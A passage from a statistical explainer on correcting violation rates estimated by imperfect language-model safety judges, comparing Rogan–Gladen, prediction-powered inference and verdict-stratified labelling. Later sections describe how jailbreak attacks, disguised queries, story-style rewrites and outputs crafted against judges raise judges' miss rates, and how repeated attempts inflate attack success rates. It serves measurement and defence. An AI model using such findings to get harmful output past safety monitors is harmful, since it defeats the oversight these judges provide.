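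The same method works for more than two categories, such as grades of severity. The analyst replaces the two error rates with a table that gives, for each true grade, the share of outputs the judge puts in each grade. Lee and colleagues simulated 1,000 items in six grades with a judge that favoured the middle ones. The judge put about 312 items in a grade that contained 250, and correcting with 200 labels lowered the count to about 265. However, the corrected counts varied more between runs. A rare grade needs its own labelled examples, so the count of severe violations would be the hardest to correct.

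### When the validation set has a different prevalence

The Rogan–Gladen correction works with an enriched validation set because it takes only two numbers from that set: the share of violations that the judge flags and the share of non-violations that it flags. Both stay the same when the mix of violations and non-violations changes, as long as the judge's behavior within each class doesn't change.

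Methods that rely on precision lack this advantage. In the enriched set described earlier, with 200 known violations and 1,000 random outputs, about 97% of flagged outputs and 2% of unflagged outputs would be violations. Applying those percentages to the 679 flagged and 99,321 unflagged responses in ordinary traffic gives a violation rate of about 2.6%, thirteen times the true rate of 0.2%, which the Rogan–Gladen correction recovers.

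Lee and colleagues simulated this kind of base-rate shift with the judge from their first simulation. They held the true rate in the target data at 50% and varied the rate in the validation set from 25% to 75%. The raw rate was always about 60%. The precision-based method averaged about 32% at one end of that range and 66% at the other. Prediction-powered inference, which adjusts the judge's average by its average error on labelled outputs, gave between 40% and 60%. The Rogan–Gladen correction stayed close to 50% throughout.

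The simulation kept the judge's sensitivity and specificity fixed, as the correction assumes. Real validation sets may not meet this assumption. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, the labelled pairs all involved AI reviews, but the researchers also applied the correction to pairs of human reviews. They call the assumption plausible but untested there.

### Is it better to have people measure the rate directly?

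An analyst with enough money for 1,000 human labels could skip the judge and have people label 1,000 random outputs. The variance of that estimate is θ(1 − θ)/m, where m is the number of labels. Lee and colleagues compare it with using the same m random outputs to measure the judge's errors, while the judge labels an unlimited number of others. For large m, the judge with correction has the lower variance only if

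(1 − θ)·FPR(1 − FPR) + θ·Se(1 − Se) ≤ θ(1 − θ)·J².

In the running example, the left side is 0.0051 and the right side is 0.0016, so human labelling is better. With 1,000 labels, its standard error is 0.14 points, compared with 0.25 for the corrected judge. The judge would need about 3.2 times as many labels to match it.

When violations are rare, the condition simplifies to roughly

FPR < Se(2Se − 1)·θ.

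At a sensitivity of 90%, the false positive rate must be below about 0.72 times the prevalence. In the running example, that limit is about 0.14%, and the judge's actual rate is 0.5%. The stricter cut-off just meets the condition, despite its lower sensitivity. A judge that catches fewer than half of rare violations cannot meet the condition at any false positive rate.

The condition is easier to satisfy when both classes are common. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, a judge can meet it only when both are above about 85%. At 90%, the judge meets it when prevalence is between 17% and 83%. Lee and colleagues measured seven judges on Chatbot Arena, and none met the condition, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On AlpacaEval, another set of human preferences, GPT-4.1-mini met it when estimating how often GPT-4 won.

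This comparison assumes that people label random outputs, which is an inefficient way to find rare false flags. If people read all 679 flagged responses in the running example, they would find 180 violations. Dividing by a sensitivity of 90% gives an estimated total of 200. If sensitivity is measured on 200 known violations, the standard error of the estimated rate is about 0.016 percentage points, roughly a tenth of the standard error from using the same 879 labels on random outputs. The sensitivity estimate is the least reliable part of this method, because the known violations may not be typical.

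### The Bayesian version

A Bayesian analysis estimates prevalence, sensitivity and specificity together. The analyst gives each one a prior distribution, which describes what values are plausible before seeing the data. The analyst then updates these distributions with the three counts from the flagged sample, the labelled violations and the labelled non-violations. The resulting posterior distribution for prevalence accounts for uncertainty about the judge's sensitivity and specificity, and gives no probability to values below zero.

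In the running example, suppose every value from 0% to 100% is equally plausible in advance for each quantity. If the validation set has five false flags among 1,000 non-violations, the posterior mean for prevalence is about 0.24%, and the shortest 95% interval runs from 0 to about 0.5%. If it has seven, the Rogan–Gladen correction gives −0.02%, while the posterior mean is about 0.17% and the interval is 0 to 0.4%. The Bayesian estimate gives more weight to lower false positive rates because a rate well above the flagged rate is impossible.

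In Flor and colleagues' simulations, the Bayesian estimate was slightly more accurate than the Rogan–Gladen correction overall, and its intervals were slightly shorter than Lang and Reiczigel's. The Bayesian estimate's main advantage came when the Rogan–Gladen correction gave impossible values.

The Bayesian method cannot make up for missing labels. When the data are weak, the prior strongly influences the estimate, so the analyst should try several priors and report how much the estimate changes. *When Bayes goes bad* (2026) finds that adjusting for characteristics of the sample can bias the estimated prevalence if the priors on those adjustments are too weak.

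### The Santa Clara antibody survey

A dispute early in the COVID-19 pandemic showed how much these details can matter. In April 2020, Eran Bendavid and colleagues tested 3,330 residents of Santa Clara County, California, for antibodies to the virus, and 50 (1.5%) tested positive. The team reweighted the sample to resemble the county's population. According to *Bayesian Beta-Binomial Prevalence Estimation Using an Imperfect Test* (2020), this raised the effective number of positive tests from 50 to 94.

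The team reported that 2.5% to 4.2% of residents had been infected, 50 to 85 times the number of confirmed cases. This implied that the virus killed 0.12% to 0.2% of those it infected, well below other estimates of 0.5% to 1%.

Gelman and Carpenter (2020) reanalysed the data in *Bayesian analysis of tests with unknown specificity and sensitivity*. In earlier trials, the test had been negative for 399 of 401 people without antibodies and positive for 103 of 122 people with them, so its measured false positive rate was 0.5% and its measured sensitivity was 84%. Without the population weights, the Rogan–Gladen correction gives a prevalence of about 1.2%.

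But two false positives among 401 people are compatible with a false positive rate from about 0.06% to 1.8%. At a rate of 1.5%, false positives could account for all 50 positive tests. Gelman and Carpenter's Bayesian interval for the unweighted prevalence was 0 to 1.8%, so the data were not strong evidence that many people had been infected.

The obvious remedy was more data on specificity, and *Exact Inference for Disease Prevalence Based on a Test with Unknown Specificity* (2020) reports that the team later increased the number of known negative samples to 3,324. It gives the original count as 371 with three false positives, rather than 401. The larger set combined results from 13 studies, and treating them as one sample assumes that the test had the same specificity in all of them. Gelman and Carpenter write that the data contradict this assumption.

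They therefore fitted a hierarchical model, which lets the error rates vary between studies and estimates how much they vary. With weak priors on that variation, the 95% interval for prevalence was 0 to 16%. The upper limit was high because only three studies had measured sensitivity, too few to rule out a very low value in Santa Clara. With a stronger prior, which assumed that error rates differ only moderately between studies, the interval was 0.1% to 2.1%.

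The same issue arises with a language-model judge when its validation set combines several sources. In Al-Tawaha and colleagues' study of office assistants, the judge's false positive rate varied widely between three sources of messages. Thousands more labels from those sources would make each estimate precise, but three rates would still be too few to predict the judge's error rate on a fourth source.

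## Correcting the rate with a labelled subsample

The Rogan–Gladen correction assumes that a judge's error rates on the validation set also hold for the outputs being measured. An analyst can avoid this assumption by having people label a random subsample of those outputs. The analyst subtracts the human violation rate from the judge's rate on the subsample, then subtracts that difference from the judge's rate on all the outputs.

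Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) developed this idea in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, which gave the method its name (PPI for short). In the running example it works like this:

1. The judge labels all 100,000 responses and flags 0.679% of them.
2. People label 1,000 of those responses, drawn at random. In a typical draw, the judge has wrongly flagged five and missed none, so its average error is 5/1,000, or 0.5%.
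3. The analyst subtracts the average error from the flagged rate, which gives 0.179%.

In symbols, if the judge makes F false flags and misses M violations among the m labelled outputs, the estimate is

θ = p − (F − M)/m.

Over many draws the average error is 0.479% (0.499% false flags minus 0.020% misses), so the estimate averages exactly 0.2%, the true rate. The estimate averages the true rate for any judge, however inaccurate, even one that is less accurate on some kinds of output than others. But the labelled outputs must come from the same population as the rest, and the judge must be fixed in advance. If the analyst used the same labels to tune the judge's prompt or cut-off, the judge would make fewer errors on them than on the other outputs.

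Survey statisticians have long used this calculation under the name of the difference estimator. Its variance has one part from each sample:

p(1 − p)/n + [(1 − θ)·FPR + θ·(1 − Se) − (p − θ)²]/m,

where n is the number of outputs the judge labels. The terms in square brackets are the variance of the judge's error on a single output. In the running example, the variance is 0.00674/100,000 + 0.00517/1,000, or about 0.00000523, and its square root is a standard error of 0.23 percentage points. Using the 1,000 human labels alone, without the judge, gives 0.14 points. The correction is valid, but the judge has made the estimate less precise.

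When violations are rare and the judge's sample is large, the variance from human labels alone depends on the number of violations, while the variance from prediction-powered inference (PPI) depends on the number of mistakes the judge makes. PPI therefore helps only if the judge makes fewer mistakes than there are violations, which means that more than half of its flags must be correct. The judge in the example has a precision of 27%, so PPI does not help there.

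PPI saved labels in the applications that Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues tested, where the outcomes were mostly far more common. For example, it needed 189 human labels instead of 449 to show that more than 20% of galaxies have spiral arms.

### Giving the judge a weight

Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023) addressed the problem of inaccurate judges in *PPI++*. Their version starts from the human labels and uses the judge to adjust them:

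θ = (human rate in the subsample) + λ·(flagged rate in the full sample − flagged rate in the subsample).

If the subsample contains more flags than usual, it probably also contains more violations, so the formula lowers the human rate by an amount that depends on the weight λ. At λ = 0 the estimate is the human rate alone, and at λ = 1 it is plain PPI. The difference in brackets is zero on average, so any fixed weight leaves the estimate unbiased and affects only its variance.

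The weight with the lowest variance is the covariance between the human and judge labels, divided by the variance of the judge's labels and by a small allowance for the judge's own sampling error:

λ* = θ(Se − p) / [p(1 − p)(1 + m/n)].

For the running example, the weight is 0.001786 / (0.00674 × 1.01), or 0.26. This is close to the judge's precision because each flag corresponds, on average, to about a quarter of a violation. Plain PPI counts each flag as a whole violation, so chance variation in the number of false flags affects it strongly.

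With the best weight, the variance is

θ(1 − θ)/m − [θ(Se − p)]² / [p(1 − p)(1 + m/n)·m],

which is 0.00000200 − 0.00000047 in the example. The standard error is 0.12 points, about what 1,300 human labels would give without a judge. The amount subtracted can never be negative. If a judge's flags have nothing to do with the human labels, the covariance and the weight are both zero, and the analyst is left with the human rate.

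This guarantee applies to large samples, because the analyst has to estimate λ from the labels. In simulations with low, medium and high noise in the predictions, Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic found that the tuned version was "essentially never worse" than human labels alone or plain PPI. But in the running example, 1,000 random labels would include no violations about one time in seven. The estimates of λ, the violation rate and its standard error would then all be zero.

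Rogan–Gladen turns out to be another member of this family. Suppose the analyst uses the random subsample to estimate the judge's sensitivity and false positive rate. The flagged rate in the subsample then equals FPR + J × (human rate), using the estimated values. Substituting this into the Rogan–Gladen formula gives

θ = (human rate) + (1/J)·(flagged rate in the full sample − flagged rate in the subsample).

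The Rogan–Gladen estimate is the tuned formula with a weight of 1/J, which is 1.12 for the example's judge. A weaker judge has a smaller J, so Rogan–Gladen gives it more weight, while PPI++ gives it less. With 1,000 random labels, the standard error of the Rogan–Gladen estimate is 0.26 points.

### Labelling by verdict

All of these methods spend human labels on a random sample, which would contain about seven flagged responses and 993 unflagged ones. Since the analyst already has the judge's verdicts, people can instead label separate random samples from the flagged and unflagged groups. Let v₁ be the share of violations among flagged outputs and v₀ the share among unflagged ones. Weighting each share by the size of its group gives

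θ = p·v₁ + (1 − p)·v₀.

In the running example, v₁ is 26.5% and v₀ is 0.020%, so the two groups contribute 0.18% and 0.02%. With m₁ labels in the flagged group and m₀ in the unflagged group, the variance is

A²/m₁ + B²/m₀, where A = p√(v₁(1 − v₁)) and B = (1 − p)√(v₀(1 − v₀)).

At the best split, one more label reduces the variance by the same amount in either group. For the flagged group that amount is roughly A²/m₁², and for the unflagged group B²/m₀². Setting them equal gives

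m₁/m₀ = A/B.

Statisticians call this Neyman allocation. In the example, A is 0.00679 × 0.441 = 0.0030 and B is 0.99321 × 0.0142 = 0.0141. The flagged group should get 0.0030/0.0171 of the labels, or about 175 of 1,000, and the unflagged group the other 825. The standard error is then (A + B)/√m = 0.0171/31.6, or about 0.05 percentage points. To match that with human labels alone, people would have to read nearly 7,000 randomly chosen responses.

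The split need not be exact. Labelling 500 responses from each group raises the standard error only to 0.06 points, and labelling all 679 flagged responses and 321 unflagged ones raises it to 0.08. But splitting the labels in proportion to group size, with seven flagged responses and 993 unflagged ones, raises it to 0.12 points. Tuned PPI has the same standard error because it in effect weights the same two shares by group size after labelling.

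The table compares the five methods, each with 1,000 human labels and 100,000 judge labels. It also includes the stricter cut-off considered earlier, which has a sensitivity of 70% and a false positive rate of 0.05%.

| Method | Weight λ, current cut-off | Standard error, current cut-off | Standard error, stricter cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 0 | 0.14 points | 0.14 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | 1.12 | 0.26 | 0.14 |
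| Plain PPI | 1 | 0.23 | 0.11 |
| Tuned PPI (PPI++) | 0.26 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Labelling by verdict, best split | – | 0.05 | 0.08 |

The stricter cut-off helps every method that uses the judge except labelling by verdict. When people check the flags, false flags do little harm, but each missed violation ends up among 99,000 harmless responses, where a sample is unlikely to include it. An analyst who plans to label by verdict should therefore prefer a judge that flags too much.

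### When the unflagged sample is clean

The standard error of 0.05 points averages over very uneven outcomes. Only about 20 of the 99,321 unflagged responses are violations, so a sample of 825 unflagged responses will contain none about 85% of the time, and the estimate will then be about 0.18%. If the sample contains one violation, it counts as 120 and raises the estimate to about 0.30%.

The usual normal interval also fails when the unflagged sample contains no violations. The formula then treats v₀ as exactly zero, so the interval, about 0.14% to 0.22% here, reflects only the uncertainty in the flagged group. It would be just as narrow if the judge had missed hundreds of violations and the sample happened to include none of them.

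The 3/n rule gives a more realistic answer. If all 825 labelled responses from the unflagged group are clean, up to 3/825 of that group, or about 361 responses, could still be violations. Adding the 180 violations in the flagged group gives an upper limit of 0.54%. With 2,000 clean labels, up to about 149 missed violations remain possible and the limit is 0.33%. Reducing the possible misses to 20 would take about 15,000 clean labels. These limits ignore the uncertainty in the flagged group, so a complete interval would be somewhat wider.

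In *Pro-Active Inference*, Wu, Nair and colleagues (2026) found that normal intervals contained the true rate less often than they should on real data at a similar prevalence. They used 142,404 card transactions, of which 223 (about 0.16%) were fraudulent, and repeated each method 1,000 times. When they labelled 2.5% of the transactions, a random sample contained between five and six frauds on average. The 95% intervals from plain PPI and from human labels alone contained the true rate 92.1% of the time, but those from methods that used a model's scores to choose what to label did so only 63% to 82% of the time.

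Learning the split from a pilot is also risky. If the pilot finds no violations among unflagged outputs, the estimate of v₀ will be zero and every remaining label will go to the flagged group. Planning for the lowest plausible sensitivity is safer. For instance, if the judge might catch only half of the violations, the best split is about 66 flagged and 934 unflagged outputs.

### Finer groups

Many judges return a score, which lets an analyst form more than two groups. In *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) studied how much this helps. They used three datasets of human preferences between model answers, as well as answers from 19 question-answering systems, where people had checked whether the cited evidence supported each answer. Because every item already had a human label, the team could estimate the average using only a quarter of the labels and compare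 it with the average over all of them.

Dividing the items into ten groups by score and sampling each in proportion to its size gave most of the benefit. On the preference data, random sampling without score groups had a mean squared error 7% to 62% higher. The best possible linear correction of the PPI type reduced the error by up to 38% without the groups, but by only another 1% to 5% with them. Grouping and correction use much of the same information, so doing both is little better than doing one. With a yes-or-no judge and groups based on its verdict, correction adds nothing, because the judge's label never varies within a group.

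Unequal splits were less reliable. Liu and colleagues used the scores to predict which groups had the most varied human labels and sampled those groups more heavily. The effect on error ranged from a 50% reduction to a 72% increase across the 19 systems. In the worst case, the rule cut the top group's labels from 25 to five because almost all its scores were close to 1, but people had accepted only 77% of those answers. Learning the split from pilot labels, with some restraint, reduced the error for 17 of the 19 systems, but the ordinary 95% intervals then contained the true value only 88% to 94% of the time.

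Liu and colleagues recommend starting with a proportional split. That is sensible for outcomes as common as theirs, but in the running example it would lose most of the benefit and more than double the standard error. Using many groups is also a poor choice when labels are scarce. In one of their datasets, splitting 100 labels across 40 groups left 30 groups with only two labels each, and using 20 groups gave a more accurate estimate.

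Groups can also be based on content instead of the score. *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* (Fisch, Maynez and colleagues, 2024) proposes this, with a separate weight λ for each group. A judge may be good at checking answers to factual questions and poor at checking open-ended ones, and one weight cannot suit both. This should help with the office assistants described earlier, where the judge's false positive rate varied widely between sources. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) describes GLIDE, a software library for these estimates that takes judge and human labels and returns corrected averages with intervals.

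### The case for PPI over Rogan–Gladen

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*. They asked how small the variance of any estimate could be when the judge has labelled a large set of items and humans have also labelled a random subset of them.

The best estimator replaces each verdict with the expected human label given that verdict. For a yes-or-no judge, it counts each flagged output as v₁ violations and each unflagged output as v₀, where v₁ and v₀ are the fractions of flagged and unflagged outputs that humans would label as violations. Plain PPI in effect uses 1 and 0 instead, which is right only for a perfect judge. Chen and colleagues show that tuned PPI and joint maximum-likelihood estimation of prevalence, sensitivity and specificity both reach the minimum variance in large samples. Unless the judge is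 perfect, plain PPI has a higher variance than these two methods, and Rogan–Gladen has a higher variance than plain PPI.

The estimators fall in this order because of their weights. The variance is lowest when the weight is λ*, which is never above 1, and rises as the weight moves away from λ* in either direction. Plain PPI uses a weight of 1, and Rogan–Gladen uses 1/J, which is further from λ*.

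The theory assumes that the choice of outputs to label does not depend on the judge's verdict. Choosing them by verdict drops this assumption, which is how it lowers the figure in the running example from 0.12 points to 0.05 with the same number of labels.

Chen and colleagues ran simulations in which they varied prevalence from 10% to 90%, and the judge's sensitivity and specificity from 60% to 80%. Each run had 2,000 outputs, of which people labelled about 20, 100 or 200. All the corrected methods gave 90% intervals that contained the true rate about 90% of the time, except that Rogan–Gladen's contained it more often than that when there were few labels. Tuned PPI's intervals were typically 35% to 55% narrower than plain PPI's. When sensitivity and specificity were both 60%, Rogan–Gladen's intervals were about ten times as wide as tuned PPI's.

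That last figure reflects the weakness of Rogan–Gladen with a poor judge more than the value of tuned PPI. A judge with 60% sensitivity and specificity can reduce the variance of the human estimate by at most 4%, so tuned PPI does well there mainly by giving the judge's labels little weight. The lowest prevalence in the simulations is also 10%, fifty times that of the running example. The variance formulas give the same ranking at 0.2%, but 1,000 random labels would include only about two violations to estimate from.

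The real-data test has the same limitation. Chen and colleagues took people's votes from Chatbot Arena on Claude Opus 4 against three other models, with 414 to 494 comparisons for each pair. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 acted as judges, and a random 10% of the human votes served as labels. Over 1,000 random splits, the 90% intervals had these average widths:

| Method | Average width of the interval |
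|---|---|
| Tuned PPI | 27 to 30 percentage points |
| Plain PPI | 35 to 44 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 76 to 96 |

In several cases the interval around the raw rate never contained the true win rate, so the rate needed correcting. But Chen and colleagues did not include an estimate from human labels alone in their comparison. With 41 to 49 human votes, the usual interval for such an estimate is about 23 to 26 points wide, slightly narrower than the one from tuned PPI. The judges had a Youden's J of only 0.14 to 0.46 and seem to have added little or nothing to the human labels.

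### Choosing between random labels and stable error rates

Lee and colleagues recommend Rogan–Gladen, while Chen and colleagues prefer tuned PPI. These recommendations are compatible because each team tested its method under conditions that met the method's assumption. Chen and colleagues always drew the labelled outputs at random from the target population, and they leave shifts in prevalence to future work. In the shift simulation described earlier, Lee and colleagues kept the judge's error rates fixed, as Rogan–Gladen requires.

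PPI can greatly overestimate the violation rate with the enriched validation set described earlier, which adds 200 known violations to 1,000 random outputs. Among those 1,200 outputs, the judge misses about 20 violations and makes about five false flags, so it appears to undercount. PPI would therefore add 1.27 points to the flagged rate and report 1.9%, almost ten times the true rate. Rogan–Gladen gives 0.2%. Reweighting would fix PPI if the analyst had enriched the set by sampling some target outputs more heavily at known rates, but it cannot help with violations collected from user reports or stress tests, which have no known sampling rate.

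Rogan–Gladen is biased when the judge's error rates on the target outputs differ from those on the validation set. Suppose the judge's false positive rate was 0.5% on the validation set but is 0.6% on the target. The corrected rate is then too high by 0.11 percentage points, more than half the true rate, and adding validation labels would not reduce the error. PPI with fresh random labels remains unbiased because it measures the judge's mistakes on the target outputs.

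The two approaches also overlap. *Prediction-Powered Inference* includes a version for data in which only the mix of classes has changed. It estimates how often the model gives each label to each true class and inverts the resulting matrix. With two classes, this gives the Rogan–Gladen formula. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues used it to count plankton in images from 2014 using human labels from 2013, when plankton made up a different share of the images.

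The main practical argument for Rogan–Gladen is that its labels can be reused. As Fiedler points out, an analyst can estimate sensitivity and specificity once and apply them to several models, whereas PPI generally needs new labels for each. Suppose an analyst compares two models, each with 100,000 responses and error rates like the example's. If both corrections use the same estimated error rates, the false positive rate cancels, and the estimated difference between the models is the difference in their flagged rates divided by J. Its standard error is about 0.04 points when J is well measured. Labelling by verdict, with 1,000 new labels for each model, gives a standard error of about 0.08 points.

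But that saving depends on the judge having the same error rates on both models. If its false positive rate is 0.1 points higher for one of them, the estimated difference is off by 0.11 points. Fiedler found a real comparison in which a shared correction ranked the wrong model ahead, with an interval that excluded the true difference. Checking for this requires human labels on some outputs from each model, which uses up part of the saving.

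Which design to use depends mostly on which outputs people can read:

| Situation | Suitable design | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| People can read any target output, and the judge has already run | Label by verdict, with far more than a proportional share of flags | Enough unflagged labels to limit the number of misses |
| People have already labelled a random sample of target outputs | Tuned PPI | Enough violations in the sample |
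| People cannot read the target outputs, or the labelled set is enriched | Rogan–Gladen | The same sensitivity and specificity on both sets |
| Many models share one judge | Rogan–Gladen with shared labels, plus a random check on each model | Error rates that do not vary between models |
| The judge is weak and violations are common | Human labels alone | Enough money for labels |

Dividing the number of confirmed flags by the judge's sensitivity, as described earlier, combines the two approaches. It works whatever the judge's false positive rate on the target, but it relies on a sensitivity measured elsewhere. A sample of 2,000 unflagged outputs with no violations can test that sensitivity only loosely.

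## When the judge's error rates change

The Rogan–Gladen correction fails when the judge's sensitivity or false positive rate differs between the validation set and the target outputs. This can happen even if the judge stays the same, because a new model may write in another style, users may ask about other subjects, or an attacker may have shaped the outputs. An analyst can easily mistake the resulting error for a change in how often the model breaks the policy.

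### More violations or more false flags?

In a base-rate shift, violations become more or less common while the judge's error rates stay the same. Precision then changes, but the correction remains valid, as shown earlier.

A change in the false positive rate can produce the same flagged rate as a base-rate shift. Suppose a developer replaces the running example's model with one that breaks the policy exactly as often, 200 times in 100,000 responses. The new model's harmless responses look more like violations, so the judge's false positive rate doubles from 0.5% to 1%. The table compares this with a model that really does break the policy more often:

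| | Old model | New model, more violations | New model, more false flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| True violations | 200 | 758 | 200 |
| True flags | 180 | 682 | 180 |
| False flags | 499 | 496 | 998 |
| Flagged rate | 0.68% | 1.18% | 1.18% |
| Rate corrected with the old error rates | 0.20% | 0.76% | 0.76% |
| Precision | 27% | 58% | 15% |

When the judge raises more false flags, the corrected rate nearly quadruples even though the model breaks policy no more often. Reading some of the flags distinguishes the two new models, while the flagged and corrected rates do not. Of 100 randomly chosen flags for each model, about 58 would be correct for the first and 15 for the second.

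People cannot detect a fall in the judge's sensitivity by checking only the outputs it flags. If the judge caught 45% of violations instead of 90%, it would make 90 correct flags and 499 false ones. An unchanged judge would produce almost the same counts for a model with half as many violations. To tell whether the judge has become less sensitive or the model breaks policy less often, people have to label unflagged outputs or test the judge on known violations from the new model.

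### Topic, model and style

A judge's overall false positive rate is an average across kinds of harmless responses. Suppose the running example's judge wrongly flags 4.1% of harmless medical responses and 0.1% of other harmless responses. If 10% of harmless responses are medical, its overall rate is 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 4.1%, or 0.5%. If the medical share rises to 22.5%, the overall rate doubles to 1%, even though the judge's error rate on each topic hasn't changed.

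Sensitivity similarly depends on the mix of violations, which can make a judge seem to favour certain models. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) found that judges appeared to favour models from their own family, but the effect disappeared once it accounted for the type of clinical error.

*Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* reports a similar bias but gives weaker evidence for it. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o each rated 40% of Claude 4.5 Opus's responses as safe, but Gemini 2.5 Flash rated 26% of Gemini 3 Pro's responses as safe and GPT-4o rated 18%. The check covered only 150 responses in total, so this gap is at most 12 responses. The disagreement also does not show which judge is wrong.

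Writing style can matter even when the content stays the same. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, took 100 responses, half of them harmful, and had a language model rewrite them as bullet points, news reports or stories. A human annotator who could not see the original labels agreed with them on at least 99% of the rewritten responses. Bullet points slightly improved all four judges' accuracy, but stories changed their errors considerably:

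| Judge | Missed, original | Missed, as stories | Wrongly flagged, original | Wrongly flagged, as stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 12% | 36% | 22% | 14% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 70% | 10% | 4% |
| LLaMA Guard 3 | 4% | 2% | 12% | 18% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 12% | 12% | 6% |

The HarmBench judge flagged 55% of the original responses and 39% of the stories, although half of each set was harmful. A model that wrote more stories would therefore look safer. Correcting the stories' 39% with the error rates from the original responses makes the estimate worse, because it gives (0.39 − 0.22) / 0.66, or 26%, about half the true rate.

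Each figure in the table is based on only 50 responses. The HarmBench judge's increase from 6 misses to 18 is unlikely to be chance, but WildGuard's increase from 1 to 6 could be. *Judge Reliability Harness* tested four judges on four benchmarks and likewise found that changes in formatting, wording or length could cause errors. None of the four was reliable in every setting.

### Outputs produced under attack

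Attacks can change prevalence and the judge's error rates at the same time. Yang and colleagues gave four models 538 plain queries and 8,877 disguised versions. Depending on the model, 0.9% to 3.4% of responses to the plain queries were unsafe, compared with 12% to 30% for the disguised versions. Two of the 21 disguises also made all seven judges miss more unsafe responses. Attackers can also alter outputs specifically to mislead judges. When Eiras and colleagues did this, WildGuard missed all 50 harmful responses, up from one.

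*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) argues that judges become almost useless under these conditions. The researchers sent 100 requests from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, to four open-weight models, some directly and the rest using automated attacks. Some attacks made thousands of slightly different attempts, and one used a judge's scores to improve its attempts.

A judge called StrongREJECT scored every output, and people then labelled only the outputs it flagged. They rated each from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance) and counted 3 or above as harmful. The researchers compared these labels with the verdicts of four other judges: Aegis-Guard, JailJudge, LlamaGuard-3 and the HarmBench classifier.

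The paper gives the number of labels as both 6,642 and 6,442, but the two batches of 2,370 and 4,272 add up to 6,642. It also describes 1,437 harmful outputs as 78% of the set and 5,205 harmless ones as 22%. These percentages appear to be swapped, because 1,437 is 22% of 6,642 and the paper reports that the lowest ratings were the most common. By these labels, nearly four in five of StrongREJECT's flags were wrong.

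To test the other judges, the researchers selected 2,746 of the labelled outputs, with equal numbers of harmful and harmless ones for each combination of model and attack, so guessing would be right half the time. The judges' average accuracy was 57% according to the text and 53% according to a figure caption. On direct requests, the HarmBench classifier's accuracy was 45% for outputs from Llama-3.1-8B and 58% for outputs from a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model.

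Changing the cut-off did not solve the problem. For Llama-3.1-8B, the chance that JailJudge gave a random harmful output a higher score than a random harmless one ranged from 48% to 64%, depending on the attack.

### How far the coin-flip result extends

The result applies only to outputs that StrongREJECT had already flagged. The researchers left the rest unlabelled because most were plain refusals, and labelling them would have used up the budget. The test therefore omits the easy cases that StrongREJECT passed and that the other judges might also have got right.

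A judge can look close to random on such a set but perform much better overall. Suppose 300 of 10,000 outputs are harmful. A first judge flags 270 of them and 970 harmless outputs, so 22% of its flags are correct, as in the audit. A second judge flags 60% of the 270 harmful outputs, half of the 970 harmless ones, and nothing else. On a balanced sample of the first judge's flags, the second judge is right 55% of the time. Over all 10,000 outputs, it has a sensitivity of 54% and a false positive rate of 5%. Its Youden's J is 0.49 overall, compared with 0.10 on the outputs the first judge flagged.

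A 5% false positive rate would still badly distort an estimate of rare violations, but it is much better than chance. The audit also cannot show how many harmful outputs StrongREJECT missed, or whether the other judges would have caught them. This is an extreme form of the verification bias described earlier.

Judges have done much better on other sets. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared judges with human labels on 596 outputs from HarmBench's validation set. A classifier trained for the task caught 97.4% of the harmful outputs with a precision of 83.5%. Developers build such classifiers for material similar to this set, so it probably shows them at their best.

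Some of the disagreement in *A Coin Flip for Safety* may also come from different definitions of harm. Its labellers could count an answer as harmful if the model tried to comply, even if the instructions it gave would not work. A judge that follows a different rule could disagree with these labels without misreading the output.

### Inflated attack success rates

The audit's warning about attack success rates does not depend on the judges being close to random. Researchers usually count an attack as successful if the judge flags at least one of its attempts. If the judge wrongly flags each harmless output with probability FPR, independently of the others, the chance of at least one false flag in N attempts is

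1 − (1 − FPR)ᴺ.

The running example's judge has a 39% chance of wrongly flagging at least one harmless answer in 100 attempts, and a 99.3% chance in 1,000. An attack that makes enough attempts will therefore appear to succeed even if the model never gives a harmful answer. The repeated-sampling attack in the audit made up to 10,000 attempts per request.

To adjust for false flags, the researchers multiply each success rate by the judge's precision. In one comparison, this moved the repeated-sampling attack from the highest success rate to the lowest. But the adjustment doesn't correct for missed violations. For single outputs, the flagged rate times precision equals Se × θ, the judge's sensitivity times the true violation rate, so if the judge catches half of the violations, the adjusted rate is half the true rate.

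The adjustment can also underestimate the chance that a request with several flagged outputs led to a real violation. If each flag independently has a 22% chance of being correct, the chance that at least one of ten is correct is 1 − 0.78¹⁰, or 92%, but the adjustment gives 22%. The true figure probably lies between the two, because flags on the same request tend to be right or wrong together. The paper recommends collecting several flagged outputs per request instead of stopping at the first. Having people read them would show whether any of them breaks policy.

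### When judges fail together

Adding more judges helped little in the audit. Three of the judges were accurate on 51% to 59% of outputs overall, but on only 17% to 30% of the outputs that all the other judges had labelled wrongly. If the judges' errors were independent, accuracy would not have fallen. The researchers also collected 971 outputs that at most one of the four judges had labelled correctly. That is 35% of the size of the balanced set, whereas independent judges with the same average accuracy would produce about 22% to 27%.

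Mistakes in the human labels could explain some of this overlap, since every competent judge would disagree with a wrong label. The researchers reviewed 90 of the outside labellers' assignments and agreed with 95% of them. The 5% they disagreed with could make up a much larger share of the cases in which all the judges appear to be wrong. Labels may also be less reliable under attack. In *Paved with True Intents* (2026), annotators reviewed prompts that a dataset had labelled safe and marked 18.7% of the adversarial ones as harmful, compared with 7.0% of the ordinary ones. Those labels are for prompts, so the figures for outputs may differ.

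Newer judges can share blind spots too. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026) examined ten responses that people had labelled harmful but a safety judge had confidently passed. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 both caught the same one and missed the other nine. Ten cases are too few to estimate a rate, but they show why an analyst measuring misses should not substitute a stronger model's verdicts for human labels.

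### Sharing one validation set between two models

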